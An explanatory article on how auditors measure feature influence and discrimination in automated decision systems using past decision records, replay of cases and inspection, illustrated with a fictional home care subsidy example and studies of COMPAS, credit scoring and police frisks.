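# Auditing automated decision systems against their own past decisions

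## What a decision record contains and what an audit can ask of it

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or gives an official a score or recommendation to use in deciding. Governments use such systems to screen immigrants and allocate social services, and companies use them to hire staff and lend money. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) includes systems whose output a person relies on only partly in making the final decision. *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions* (Rieke, Bogen and Robinson) gives the example of mortgage lending, where a program turns a credit file into a score and an analyst weighs the score together with the application. An audit evaluates such a system for the sake of accountability. The auditor may be a regulator, a journalist, a researcher or a firm hired by the operator, and often has little evidence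 except the decisions the system has already made.

A decision record is a stored list of past cases, with one row per case. Each row holds the case's features and its outcome. Features are the inputs that describe the case, such as age, income or the number of earlier arrests. The outcome may be a yes or no, a number or a place in a ranking. Cobbe and colleagues would have organisations keep much more, including time stamps, the version of the system then running, exceptional events, and what human users entered or did. They want the record to show what actually happened in each case, because daily practice tends to drift from written procedure. Some laws oblige operators to keep logs, but the records that reach outside auditors often contain less than Cobbe and colleagues propose.

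The outcome in a decision record is what the system decided, which is different from what happened to the person afterwards. COMPAS, a program used in US criminal justice, scores how likely a defendant is to offend again. The news organisation ProPublica published a dataset that holds both the scores and whether the defendants reoffended. An audit of the program's decisions studies the scores, while an audit of its accuracy also needs the later event. Even that event may only stand in for something else. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2018), in *How to (partially) evaluate automated decision systems*, relay the objection that COMPAS predicts arrests for future crimes and not the crimes themselves. With a welfare subsidy, no later event shows whether an applicant qualified, so an audit has to compare the decision with the stated rule, meaning the criteria that the law or the operator says decide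 the outcome.

Some software applies its stated rule literally, because a programmer has written the rule into the code as a condition. Rieke and colleagues give the example of a few lines of code that return "true" if a person is 21 or older. Anyone who can read the code can find the criterion, though even experts miss things in a program of many thousands of lines. In a learned system, nobody writes the criteria down. Its developers collect past cases with their outcomes, called the training data, and run a procedure that searches for a mathematical function from features to outcomes that fits those cases. The result is a set of numerical weights, and most people find it very hard to reason about a model with more than two features, let alone thousands. Training data and a decision record can look identical, since both are lists of cases with outcomes, but the training data come before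 the system and the decision record shows what the system then did.

### A small example

A fictional municipality uses software to decide applications for a home care subsidy. An assessor gives each applicant a need score, with higher scores for greater need. The software receives this score and the applicant's income and district. Its record holds eight decisions.

| Case | Need score | Income (hundreds of euros) | District | Outcome |
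|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | North | granted |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | North | granted |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | North | granted |
| 4 | 3 | 14 | North | refused |
| 5 | 7 | 11 | South | refused |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | South | granted |
| 7 | 4 | 16 | South | refused |
| 8 | 2 | 20 | South | refused |

The stated rule grants the subsidy when need is at least 5 and income is at most 15 (1,500 euros). Seven of the eight decisions match it, but in case 5 the system refused an applicant who meets both conditions. The rule does not include district, although the software receives it. District can act as a proxy, a feature that carries information about another feature, possibly a legally protected one such as ethnicity.

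Eight rows are few enough for arithmetic by hand but far too few for a statistical sample, and even much longer records can mislead. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending among people on parole in the US state of Georgia. It measured the difference in how often the model labels Black and white people as future reoffenders, using samples of the sizes an auditor might receive. When the true gap was 7 percentage points against Black people, more than a tenth of the 1,000-row samples and a quarter of the 500-row samples showed a bias against white people instead.

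### Influence, contradiction and the stated rule

An auditor can use the table to examine which features drove the outcomes. A feature's influence is a number for how much it matters to the outcome under a stated definition (there are several definitions, and they need not agree). The system refused three of the four applicants from South and one of the four from North. This raw difference overstates whatever district may have contributed, because the stated rule by itself accounts for two of the southern refusals, cases 7 and 8. The US Federal Reserve Board faced the same difficulty on a far larger scale when it examined credit scoring. Rieke and colleagues recount that it took 3.7 million anonymised credit records, with demographic data added, and built its own models of the scores to find out whether any of the credit characteristics stood in for race. It concluded that those it tested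 did not.

An auditor can also check whether the decisions contradict each other. Case 2 received the subsidy with a need score of 6 and an income of 12. Case 5 had greater need and less income, and received nothing. If greater need and lower income both count in an applicant's favour, these decisions conflict, and an auditor can see that without knowing the rule. The reasoning comes from case law, where a court that has upheld a weak claim is expected to uphold a stronger one of the same kind. *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to software. It treats each row of a dataset as a case and the whole dataset as a body of precedents, then measures how many of the cases are consistent with the rest.

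An auditor can also check the decisions against the stated rule, which is a standard from outside the record. The auditor applies the rule to each row and compares the result with the recorded outcome. Here, seven of the eight match, or 87.5 per cent. This figure covers only these eight cases, and it does not establish that the software contains the rule, since a learned system can match a rule without following it. Rieke and colleagues describe cryptographic techniques that could let a system prove it had decided every case under rules announced beforehand, but found them not yet in common use.

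The municipality's rule never penalises an applicant for greater need or lower income. A system that always followed it could not have granted case 2 and refused case 5, so the contradiction proves that at least one of the two decisions broke the rule, though not which one. This proof holds only if the record includes every feature the rule uses. If the rule also had a condition on savings, for instance, the refusal in case 5 might have followed the rule.

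### Records only, replay and inspection

How much of this an auditor can settle depends on what the operator discloses, either voluntarily or because a court or statute requires it. In a records-only audit, the auditor sees the decision record but cannot run the system. ProPublica examined COMPAS using records it got through a public records request. Koulish and Evans used records obtained through court orders for their 2021 audit of the US immigration enforcement agency's risk tool. Zaccour and colleagues, who collect these examples, found that auditors of public-sector algorithms most often see only a sample of inputs and outputs.

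Some auditors get only totals, without rows for individual decisions. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the algorithm that the Dutch tax administration used to look for fraud in childcare allowances. The institute had only the total numbers of right and wrong classifications for each gender. These were enough to compare the groups, and they later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. But the institute could not have used them to find a pair like cases 2 and 5, because that requires individual records.

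The law sometimes requires audits to use past data. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, and its implementing rules call for historical data from the tools' use. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules allow artificial test data only where there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result, and that they do not specify what model the auditor should use to judge significance.

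Replay means running a past case through the system again, unchanged or with chosen inputs altered. An auditor could resubmit case 5 with North in place of South to see whether the system still refuses it. The record alone cannot show this, because it contains no northern applicant with a need score of 7 and an income of 11. In a similar test, the Consumer Federation of America asked large US insurers for quotes for an invented customer, changing only the marital status, and found that single, separated, widowed and divorced people got higher quotes than married ones.

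Cen and Alur compare this sort of access to crash-testing a car, and argue that auditors should never have less, since the results undoubtedly come from the system under audit. They call it black-box access. Zaccour and colleagues use the same term for auditors who only observe past inputs and outputs, so a reader can't tell from the term alone whether anybody ran the system. The argument for replay is good when an auditor wants to know how a feature affects the outcome. It is weaker when the auditor wants to know what happened to the applicant in case 5, because the version running today may not be the version that refused her, and replaying the software leaves out any official who took part in the decision.

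In an inspection, the auditor also examines the model and its training data. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik say that an auditor would ideally have the data, source code and internal documents for the whole system, including third-party components, and would interview its designers. None of the case studies they review came close to that level of access.

Inspection can add evidence of intent. US regulators knew from road tests that diesel Volkswagens emitted illegal amounts of nitrogen oxides, but according to Rieke and colleagues, strong evidence of deliberate cheating emerged only when researchers found the code responsible. Inspecting the training data alone is a poor substitute for running the system. Cen and Alur note that the same data can produce many different models, which may differ widely in accuracy and fairness.

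### Why agreement with past decisions is not correctness

An auditor who measures a system against past decisions may start treating those decisions as the right answers, as many people do. Some researchers explain a learned system's decision by pointing to similar examples in its training data. *A Fortiori Case Based Reasoning From Theory to Data* (van Woerkom, 2024) reports one argument for this practice, which is that such examples typically serve as a "gold standard" for the system.

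St George's Hospital Medical School in London had a standard of that kind. From 1982 to 1986 it used a program, built on past admissions data, to choose which applicants to interview. *Incident 43* in the AI Incident Database reports that the program agreed with the admissions panel in 90 to 95 per cent of cases, which led the school to make it the main method of initial screening. In 1986 lecturers at the school recognised that the program was biased against women and members of ethnic minorities and reported it to the Commission for Racial Equality. *A Blot on the Profession*, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, records that the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination in its admissions policy. The agreement rate measured how closely the program matched the panel, so it could not have shown whether the panel chose fairly.

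A model trained on accurate records of past outcomes can still lead to bad decisions. In the mid-1990s, a team that included Rich Caruana trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with a history of asthma. Rieke and colleagues explain that these patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them sooner. A hospital that had used the model to decide who could safely wait for treatment would have made these patients wait.

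A record without contradictions doesn't guarantee that the decisions followed the stated rule either. Suppose the municipality's software had granted the subsidy only to applicants with a need score of 8 or more. The applicants in cases 1 and 6 would have received it, the other six would not, and no refused applicant would have had as strong a claim as a successful one. The record would be consistent, but the applicants in cases 2, 3 and 5 would have been wrongly refused, because the stated rule entitles them to the money.

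The opposite can happen when an organisation corrects a mistake. Suppose the municipality wrongly refused case 5, noticed the error, fixed the software and then granted cases 2 and 3. Both applicants had weaker claims than the applicant in case 5, so correcting the mistake created two contradictions in the record. If the municipality had refused them too, the record would have stayed consistent, but two more entitled applicants would have gone without.

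Peters, Bex and Prakken (2022) write in *Justifications derived from inconsistent case bases using authoritativeness* that collections of cases are often inconsistent in practice, and that cutting one down to a consistent subset is possible but undesirable. They keep the conflicting cases and take each precedent's authority into account. In the imagined history, the later decisions deserve more authority than the refusal in case 5, and the remedy is to reopen that case. But the municipality's table has no dates, so an auditor who has only the table cannot tell a corrected error from one the software is still making.

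## Estimating the influence of each feature from records alone

An auditor who has only the municipality's table can still estimate how strongly each feature influenced the outcomes. Kenneth Hammond and other psychologists developed a method for doing this with human judges from the 1950s onwards, long before anyone applied it to software. In this method, called policy capturing, a researcher collects a person's past judgments and the cues that person saw, such as grades or symptoms, and fits an equation that predicts the judgments from the cues. The researcher then uses the equation's weights to describe the person's policy.

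Robyn Dawes applied this method to a graduate admissions committee in a 1971 study. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* mentions the study, which dealt with predicting faculty ratings of graduate students, and *Model vs Expert*, an online reading list signed "Thomas Bayes", reproduces the study's abstract. A weighted sum of the variables the committee considered predicted students' success better than the committee did. A weighted sum could also reproduce the committee's judgments, and this model too predicted success better than the committee. A common explanation is that an equation applies the same weights every time, while people get tired or distracted.

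The abstract describes the model of the committee as "paramorphic", meaning that it reproduces the committee's judgments but not necessarily the thinking behind them. Dawes (1972) argued in the subtitle of *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that even random linear models are superior to real judges. If weights chosen at random can predict well, then good predictions are poor evidence that an equation has the right weights. The same problem affects every method that audits software from records alone.

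Houston's *The Use of Judgement Analysis and A Modified Canonical JAN* describes a technique that captures each evaluator's policy with a separate regression, then groups evaluators whose policies are similar. An auditor could do the same with the officials who use a program, or with successive versions of the program, if the records show which official or version decided each case.

### Regression on past decisions

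When the outcome is a yes or no, the usual equation is a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a grant, $p/(1-p)$ is the odds, and each $x$ is a feature. The fitting procedure finds the coefficients $\beta$ that make the recorded outcomes most probable.

The calculation can be checked by hand when district is the only feature. In the municipality's record, the software granted three northern applications and refused one, so the odds of approval were 3. In the South it granted one and refused three, so the odds were 1/3. Dividing 3 by 1/3 gives an odds ratio of 9. If North is coded as 1 and South as 0, the fitted equation for the log-odds is −1.10 + 2.20 × North, and raising e to the power of 2.20 also gives about 9.

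For a numerical feature, the coefficient describes the effect of one more unit. If the coefficient for need were 0.7, each extra point would roughly double the odds, but not the probability. An applicant with a 50 per cent chance would move to 67 per cent, and one with a 10 per cent chance to 18 per cent. The sign of a coefficient shows whether a feature counted for or against applicants, and an auditor can use these signs when searching for contradictory decisions.

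The odds ratio of 9 does not adjust for need or income. An auditor would normally add both to the equation, so that the coefficient for district compares applicants who are alike in need and income. This calculation fails with these eight rows because need and district together separate the outcomes perfectly. If one adds three points to every northern need score, all the granted applications score 8 or more and all the refused ones 7 or less. Larger coefficients therefore always fit better, and the procedure never settles on finite values. Human judges are usually inconsistent enough to prevent this, but software that applies a fixed cut-off may produce perfect separation even in a long record. Analysts penalise large coefficients to get finite estimates, but those estimates depend partly on the size of the penalty.

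### Counting pairs that differ in one feature

A logistic regression also assumes that the features combine by weighted addition. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, wanted a measure that assumes nothing about the inside of the system. They look for pairs of recorded cases that are identical except in one feature, and count how often the outcomes differ. For feature $i$ the measure is

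$$\chi_i = \sum_{a \in B}\ \sum_{b:\,(a_{-i},b)\in B} \left|v(a_{-i},b) - v(a)\right|$$

$B$ is the set of recorded cases and $v(a)$ is the outcome of case $a$, with 1 for granted and 0 for refused. The case $(a_{-i},b)$ has the value $b$ for feature $i$ and otherwise matches $a$. Each term is 1 if the outcome changes and 0 if it doesn't. Every pair counts twice, once from each case.

Datta and colleagues derive this formula from three requirements. Renaming the features or their values must not change the result. A feature that never makes a difference in the record must get zero. If an auditor splits the refused cases into two batches and measures each against the same granted cases, the two results must add up to the result for the whole, and the same applies to splitting the granted cases. They prove that any measure meeting all three requirements is this count multiplied by a constant.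 Game theorists normally require a broader kind of additivity, but Datta and colleagues show that it would force every feature's influence to zero.

The researchers tested the measure on Google's advertising. Their software browsed a news site as 1,200 simulated users, with profiles that combined two genders, three age bands and two languages. Language had the strongest influence found on any single advertisement. That advertisement was in Spanish, and Google showed it only to users who had chosen Spanish in their settings. This shows that the measure can detect an influence known to exist. The result also depended on having every pair of profiles the measure needed, which the researchers had because they created all twelve profiles themselves.

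The municipality's record contains no such pair. All eight applicants have different need scores and different incomes, so any two differ in at least two features. The measure is therefore zero for need, income and district, although something must have driven the decisions. Datta and colleagues warn that a partial record may contain no usable pairs. In *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017) computed the measure on their own data and got zero for every feature because the data had no usable pairs.

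An auditor can produce pairs by making the features coarser. Suppose the table recorded only whether need was at least 5 and whether income was at most 15. Cases 1, 2 and 3 would each differ from case 4 in need alone and from case 5 in district alone, with the opposite outcome each time. That makes three pairs for need, three for district and none for income. But the cut-offs come from the stated rule, and the auditor is trying to find out whether the software follows that rule. The coarser table also gives cases 5 and 6 the same profile although their outcomes differ, and the formula requires one outcome per profile.

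### Influence on a single decision

Sliwinski and colleagues drop the need for matching pairs. They let every recorded case count, with a weight that depends on its distance from the decision under study. The influence of the features on the outcome of case $x$ is

$$\phi(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} (y - x)\,\alpha(\lVert y - x\rVert)\,\mathbb{1}(c(x)=c(y))$$

The term $y-x$ lists the differences between the two cases, feature by feature. The function $\alpha$ converts the distance between them into a nonnegative weight. The last factor is +1 if the two cases had the same outcome and −1 if they did not. A positive result for a feature means that, around case $x$, higher values of the feature are associated with the outcome that $x$ received.

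The formula follows from six axioms:

- Adding the same amount to a feature in every case changes nothing.
- Rotating or mirroring the whole dataset rotates or mirrors the influences with it.
- The influences change continuously as the data change.
- Swapping the two outcome labels throughout changes nothing.
- Evidence counts in the expected direction. If someone blames a refused loan on old age, finding an older person who was also refused must not weaken the claim, and finding an older person who got the loan must not strengthen it.
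- If coin tosses had decided all the other outcomes, the expected influence of every feature would be zero.

Sliwinski and colleagues prove that a measure satisfies all six axioms if and only if it has the form above for some choice of $\alpha$. They call this family monotone influence measures. The fifth axiom requires features whose values have a natural order, so it suits income or age better than profession.

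Case 5, the refused southern applicant, shows how the sum works. North is coded as 1 and South as 0, and the weight is one divided by the squared distance, as in the paper's experiments. Compared with case 5, case 2 has one point less need, one unit more income and a northern address, so the squared distance is 3. Case 2 had the opposite outcome, so it contributes +1/3 for need, −1/3 for income and −1/3 for North. Adding the contributions of all seven other cases gives −0.44 for need, +0.41 for income and −0.68 for North. Because case 5 was refused, the negative totals mean that greater need and a northern address are associated with grants. By this measure, district had the most influence on the outcome of case 5.

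The ranking depends on the units, however. If the table gave income in euros instead of hundreds of euros, income would dominate every distance, and its influence on case 5 would be more than forty times that of district. None of the six axioms rules this out. Before calculating, an auditor has to decide how many euros count as much as one point of need, and should report the choice.

Experiments with photographs show how much the method depends on the data. The dataset contained 12,156 small images of happy and sad faces, with each pixel treated as a feature. For one happy face, the measure pointed to a bright mouth with dark corners, and shifting the picture in the direction of the influences seemed to widen the smile. For a tilted face, it gave nothing meaningful, probably because the dataset had few tilted faces.

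The researchers also examined the Strategic Subject List, on which the Chicago Police Department scored people with arrest records from 0 to 500 for their risk of being involved in a shooting. The algorithm used eight attributes, which did not include race or sex. The researchers had 398,684 records that also included race, sex and the year of the person's latest contact with the police. They adapted the formula to scores and applied it to individuals. For one 18-year-old, it gave an influence of 45 to the year of latest contact, 39 to race and 22 to a narcotics arrest, the only one of the three that the algorithm used.

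Race was estimated to have influence because it was correlated with attributes that the algorithm did use. Sliwinski and colleagues conclude that an auditor cannot establish from such data that race is not an input, and would have to run the system to do so. This is a serious limit because auditors often want to know, above all, whether a system uses race.

### Sharing out the credit with the Shapley value

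Correlated features also make it hard to divide the credit for an outcome. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, was designed to divide a joint gain among the players in a cooperative game. Here the features take the place of the players. Each feature joins the others in every possible order, and its share is the average of what it adds on joining:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

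$N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $v(S)$ is the value of a set $S$ of features, which the auditor has to define. One well-known definition is based on how the outcome changes when inputs are randomised, which requires running the system. With records alone, the auditor can define the value of a set as the accuracy of the best rule that uses only those features.

Every applicant in the table has a different income, so an unrestricted rule could reproduce all eight outcomes from income alone. The example therefore allows only monotone rules, in which greater need, lower income or a northern address can never turn a grant into a refusal.

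| Features the rule may use | Outcomes it can match, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| none | 4 |
| need | 7 |
| income | 6 |
| district | 6 |
| need and income | 7 |
| need and district | 8 |
| income and district | 7 |
| all three | 8 |

With no features, the best rule gives everyone the same answer and matches four outcomes. The three features can be added in six orders. For each order, the next table shows how many more outcomes the best rule matches when each feature is added.

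| Order of joining | Need | Income | District |
|---|---|---|---|
| need, income, district | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| need, district, income | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| income, need, district | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| income, district, need | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| district, need, income | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| district, income, need | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1.83 | 0.83 | 1.33 |

Each outcome accounts for 12.5 percentage points of accuracy. Need is therefore credited with 22.9 points, district with 16.7 and income with 10.4. These shares add up to 50 points, the difference in accuracy between using all the features and using none. The shares always add up to this difference, which is one reason the method is popular.

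Income gets its share only in the orders where it is added before need, because it adds nothing once need is included. In this record, applicants with greater need tend to have lower incomes, so income can partly stand in for need when need is absent. The stated rule contains an income limit, but every applicant with a need score of 5 or more was below it, so the limit never decided a case. A program without an income limit could have produced the same eight outcomes. The 10.4 points measure how much income helps predict the outcomes and don't show whether the software uses it.

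District's share depends on case 5 alone. If the software had granted that case, as the stated rule requires, need would get 25 points, income 12.5 and district none. An auditor who reported only that district accounts for a third of the gain would be presenting one refusal as a precise measurement. A single case has much less weight in a real record with thousands of rows, but it is still worth repeating the calculation without the cases that contradict the rest, to see which shares remain.

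### Which features to control for

The result of a regression depends on which features the auditor includes. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, describe two opposite mistakes. The first, omitted-variable bias, arises when the decision-maker used relevant information that is missing from the record. If loan officers consider payment history, which is correlated with race but missing from the data, the regression can attribute the effect of payment history to race and suggest discrimination where there is none.

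Included-variable bias arises when the auditor controls for a factor that should not affect the decision. In 1955, the Duke Power Company began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, which kept out most of its Black employees. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court found that the requirement had little to do with job performance and was illegal. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have compared Black and white workers with the same schooling, hiding the effect of the disputed requirement.

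This effect can be large. Jung and colleagues studied 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44 per cent of the white people they stopped and 57 per cent of the Black people, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.7. When the researchers controlled for everything officers had recorded before the frisk, the ratio fell to about 1.2. One recorded reason, "furtive movements", was correlated with race but only weakly predicted whether the person had a weapon, so controlling for it made the frisks look more justified than they were.

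Their alternative, risk-adjusted regression, uses the features other than race only to estimate risk. The researchers first fitted a model to stops that had led to a frisk, estimating how likely officers were to find a weapon from all the recorded features, including race. They then regressed the decision to frisk on race and this estimated risk alone. Black and Hispanic pedestrians had about twice the odds of being frisked as white pedestrians who were equally likely to be armed. This disparity is larger than the raw one because the white pedestrians police stopped were more likely to be carrying a weapon (2.7 per cent, against 1.5 per cent for Black pedestrians and 1.7 per cent for Hispanic pedestrians).

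An officer may have noticed something the form does not record. Jung and colleagues allowed for a hidden factor that could as much as triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and that could have any frequency in each group. A disparity remained in every case they considered. To check that tripling was a generous allowance, they used simulated data with a known disparity, deleted 20 of the recorded reasons for the stop, and found that their range of estimates still included the true disparity.

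They also ran a simulation in which race played no part in the decision to frisk. The regression with every control correctly showed almost no effect of race, while the risk-adjusted one correctly showed a disparity of 1.6 to 1.7, since the simulated officers frisked people for reasons unrelated to risk. An auditor of the municipality should therefore control for every other input if she wants to know whether the software uses district at all, but only for what justifies a grant if she wants to know whether southern applicants do worse without good reason.

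Risk adjustment needs a later event that shows whether a decision was sound, such as a weapon found or a loan repaid. The municipality's subsidy has no such event, so the auditor can control for the stated rule instead. Case 5 is then the only remaining difference between the districts, and an investigation should start there.

Omitted variables are less of a problem with software than with police officers, because a program can only use the inputs it receives. If the record contains every input and no official altered the outcome, no relevant feature is missing, but outside auditors rarely know that both conditions hold.

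Even a well-chosen regression gives one average for each group. In the New York data, police frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk Black people, but they frisked high-risk Black people more often than high-risk Hispanic people. A single odds ratio between these two groups would depend on how many people were at each level of risk, and it could hide the fact that each group was frisked more often than the other at some level.

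### Many models fit the same record

An auditor who avoids both kinds of bias may still find that several models fit the record about equally well but imply different explanations of it. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. In the municipality's record, for example, a monotone rule that uses only need makes one mistake in eight, and so does one that uses only income and district. No feature is therefore indispensable unless the auditor tolerates no mistakes, in which case need and district both are, because no monotone rule that omits either one matches all eight outcomes.

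Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turn this into a general method. They first measure how much one model relies on a feature by scrambling the feature's values across the cases, so that it no longer carries any information about the outcome, and dividing the model's error after scrambling by its error before. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means scrambling doubles its error. The auditor does this to models she has fitted to the record, so she doesn't need to run the system.

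They then look for the lowest and highest ratio among all the models of a chosen type that predict nearly as well as a reference model. Write $e(f)$ for the error of model $f$, $r(f)$ for its ratio and $f_0$ for the reference model. If the auditor tolerates an extra error of $\epsilon$, the two ends of the range are

$$r_{\text{low}} = \min\{\,r(f) : e(f) \le e(f_0) + \epsilon\,\}, \qquad r_{\text{high}} = \max\{\,r(f) : e(f) \le e(f_0) + \epsilon\,\}$$

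Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS scores for 3,373 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. They fitted flexible models to predict the program's score for violent reoffending, and kept those whose error was within about 10 per cent of the reference model's. The range was 1.00 to 1.56 for race and sex together, and 1.77 to 3.61 for age, number of earlier offences and whether the current charge was a felony. The reference model alone would have given only the single values 1.09 and 2.78.

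The range is better for ruling out heavy reliance than for proving any reliance. Its lower end for race and sex is 1.00, which means some good model predicts the scores without using either, so these data can't show that COMPAS relies on them. The upper end suggests that neither dominates the score. That conclusion holds only if the models that Fisher and colleagues considered include a good one that relies on race and sex, or on unmeasured proxies for them, as much as COMPAS does. Checking this requires access to the program. In simulations where the chosen type of model was badly wrong, the ranges often missed the true value, and larger samples generally made this worse because the ranges narrowed around a biased answer.

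A low figure for race also doesn't settle whether other features act as proxies for it. Fisher and colleagues point out that police arrest some groups more often than their behaviour explains, particularly for minor and drug-related offences. The number of earlier offences can therefore be both a reasonable predictor of risk and a proxy for race. They classify it as an acceptable feature, and a reader who disagrees will draw a different conclusion from the same two ranges.

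When features are correlated, an auditor can also measure how much a model relies on information that only one feature provides. Fisher and colleagues suggest scrambling that feature only among cases that are alike in everything else. To find out what wealth adds to a prediction of promotion, for example, an auditor would swap wealth values among people of the same age. This also avoids testing the model on combinations that could never occur. But the method needs matching cases, and the municipality's table has none. For such data, Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting the feature from the others and scrambling only the part the prediction leaves unexplained, which works if that part doesn't depend on the other features.

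*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) considers a whole set of good models and also allows for features missing from the record. It defines $\tau$ as the largest shift in a feature's importance that could result from fixing the unrecorded features at particular values. It then gives bounds on importance, with an allowed probability that the true figure lies outside them. Since the record has no data on the missing features, an auditor would presumably have to assume a value for $\tau$, and a cautious assumption will make the bounds wide.

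## Measuring influence by replaying past cases with changed inputs

An auditor who can run the municipality's software no longer has to guess which of several models resembles it. She begins by resubmitting the eight recorded cases unchanged. If an outcome differs from the record, the software has changed since the decision, an official overrode the software's result, or the record is missing an input. She has to find out which before she relies on further results. If all eight outcomes match, she changes one feature of one case, runs the software again and notes whether the outcome changes. She repeats this with other values, cases and features, and counts how often the outcome changes.

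Suppose the software ignores income and grants northern applications when need is at least 5 and southern ones when need is at least 8. The auditor doesn't know these rules, which produce all eight recorded outcomes. She replays every case with each of the eight recorded need scores, for a total of 64 replays, and then does the same with the eight recorded districts and the eight recorded incomes.

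| Feature redrawn | Outcomes that change | Share |
|---|---|---|
| need | 26 of 64 | 41% |
| district | 12 of 64 | 19% |
| income | 0 of 64 | 0% |

When the replays change the need score, each of the three successful northern applicants loses the subsidy at scores of 2, 3 and 4, for a total of nine changed decisions. Case 4 gains it at the five scores of 5 or more. In the South, case 6 loses it at the six scores below 8, and cases 5, 7 and 8 each gain it at 8 and 9. District affects the decision only for need scores from 5 to 7, so changing it alters the outcome only in cases 2, 3 and 5. For each of these cases, the decision changes in the four replays that move the applicant to the other district.

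The zero for income also indicates that the program did not apply the stated income limit of 15 in these replays. If it had, it would have refused the four successful applicants whenever they were assigned an income of 16 or 20, but it never refused them in those cases.

### Quantitative Input Influence

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, gave this procedure a general form. The influence of feature $i$ is

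$$\iota^{Q}(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i)$$

$X$ is a case drawn at random from the record. $X_{-i}U_i$ is the same case, except that feature $i$ now has the value from a second case, drawn independently of the first. $Q$, the quantity of interest, is whatever the auditor wants to explain, such as the share of women the system approves. In the table above, $Q$ is the probability that a case keeps the outcome it received. That probability is 1 before the redraw, so the influence is simply the share of replays that change the outcome:

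$$\iota(i) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{x}\sum_{u} \mathbb{1}\big[c(x_{-i},u_i) \neq c(x)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the system, $n$ is the number of recorded cases, and $x$ and $u$ each run through all of them.

Replay draws values independently to break the correlations between features. In the municipality's record, need and income have a correlation of −0.93, so the estimate from records alone attributed some influence to income. Replay separates the two by giving a poor applicant's income to someone with little need, and it shows that the software does not respond to income at all.

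Changing one feature at a time can also miss an influence. If a system approves only people who are both old and rich, then changing only the age or only the income of someone young and poor makes no difference. Datta, Sen and Zick trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single feature had any influence on the prediction.

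They therefore also redraw sets of features together, taking all the new values from the same second case. Redrawing need and district together changes 32 of the municipality's 64 outcomes, fewer than the sum of their separate counts, 38. They can use the Shapley value to divide these 32 changes among the features, which allows a closer comparison with the estimate from records alone.

| Feature | Share from records alone (points) | Share from replay (points) |
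|---|---|---|
| need | 22.9 | 35.9 |
| district | 16.7 | 14.1 |
| income | 10.4 | 0 |

Both columns add up to 50, but the first divides up a gain in accuracy, while the second divides up the proportion of outcomes that changed. The records-only estimate ranked the features correctly and was close for district, but it made a serious mistake in giving income any share.

The quantity of interest can also be a difference between groups. The software approved 75 per cent of northern applicants and 25 per cent of southern ones, a gap of 50 points. After the auditor redraws district, the northern rate falls to 50 per cent and the southern rate rises to 37.5 per cent, which leaves a gap of 12.5 points. District's influence on the gap is therefore 37.5 points. The remaining gap reflects differences in need, since three northern applicants and two southern ones had a need score of 5 or more.

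To compare their measure with ordinary statistics, Datta, Sen and Zick trained four types of model on the census data and on a survey of young Americans, which they used to predict whether a person had ever been arrested. They trained each model once with gender as an input and once without it. For the simplest model of arrests, a logistic regression, the influence of gender was 0.135 with the input and exactly 0 without it. The correlation between gender and the prediction fell only from 0.265 to 0.253, so an auditor looking only at correlations could not have told the two versions apart.

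In another test, they planted discrimination in the data by assigning people to postal codes at random and having the classification reject every member of a protected group in some of those codes. As they increased the share of discriminatory codes, the measured influence of gender on the census model rose almost in proportion.

They also produced reports on individuals. A model classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he reported capital gains of more than $14,000. Only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes, so he might well have suspected that his ethnicity or country of origin was the reason. His report listed marital status, position in the household and education as the main reasons. The arrest model flagged a Black man with no history of drug use or smoking, and his report listed race, year of birth and gender as the main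 reasons. Neither model was in actual use, but the reports show how replay could confirm or correct a person's suspicions about a decision.

### Influence through proxies

A feature that the system doesn't receive always has zero influence by this measure, even if the system discriminates through a proxy. In redlining, US lenders left race out of their decisions but used postal codes, which in a segregated city reveal much the same thing. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, wanted a measure that would also count such indirect influence. Their method removes a feature's information from all the other features and then measures how much worse the system performs. It has five steps:

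1. Choose the feature to remove, such as race. If it is a number, sort its values into ranges and treat each range as a group.
2. Take another feature, such as income, and list its values in order within each group.
3. At each rank, find the median of the groups' values. These medians form a compromise distribution.
4. Give each person the compromise value for his or her rank. Afterwards every group has the same distribution of incomes, so income no longer reveals race. Repeat this for every other feature.
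5. Run the system on the altered cases, without retraining it, and compare its accuracy with what it was before.

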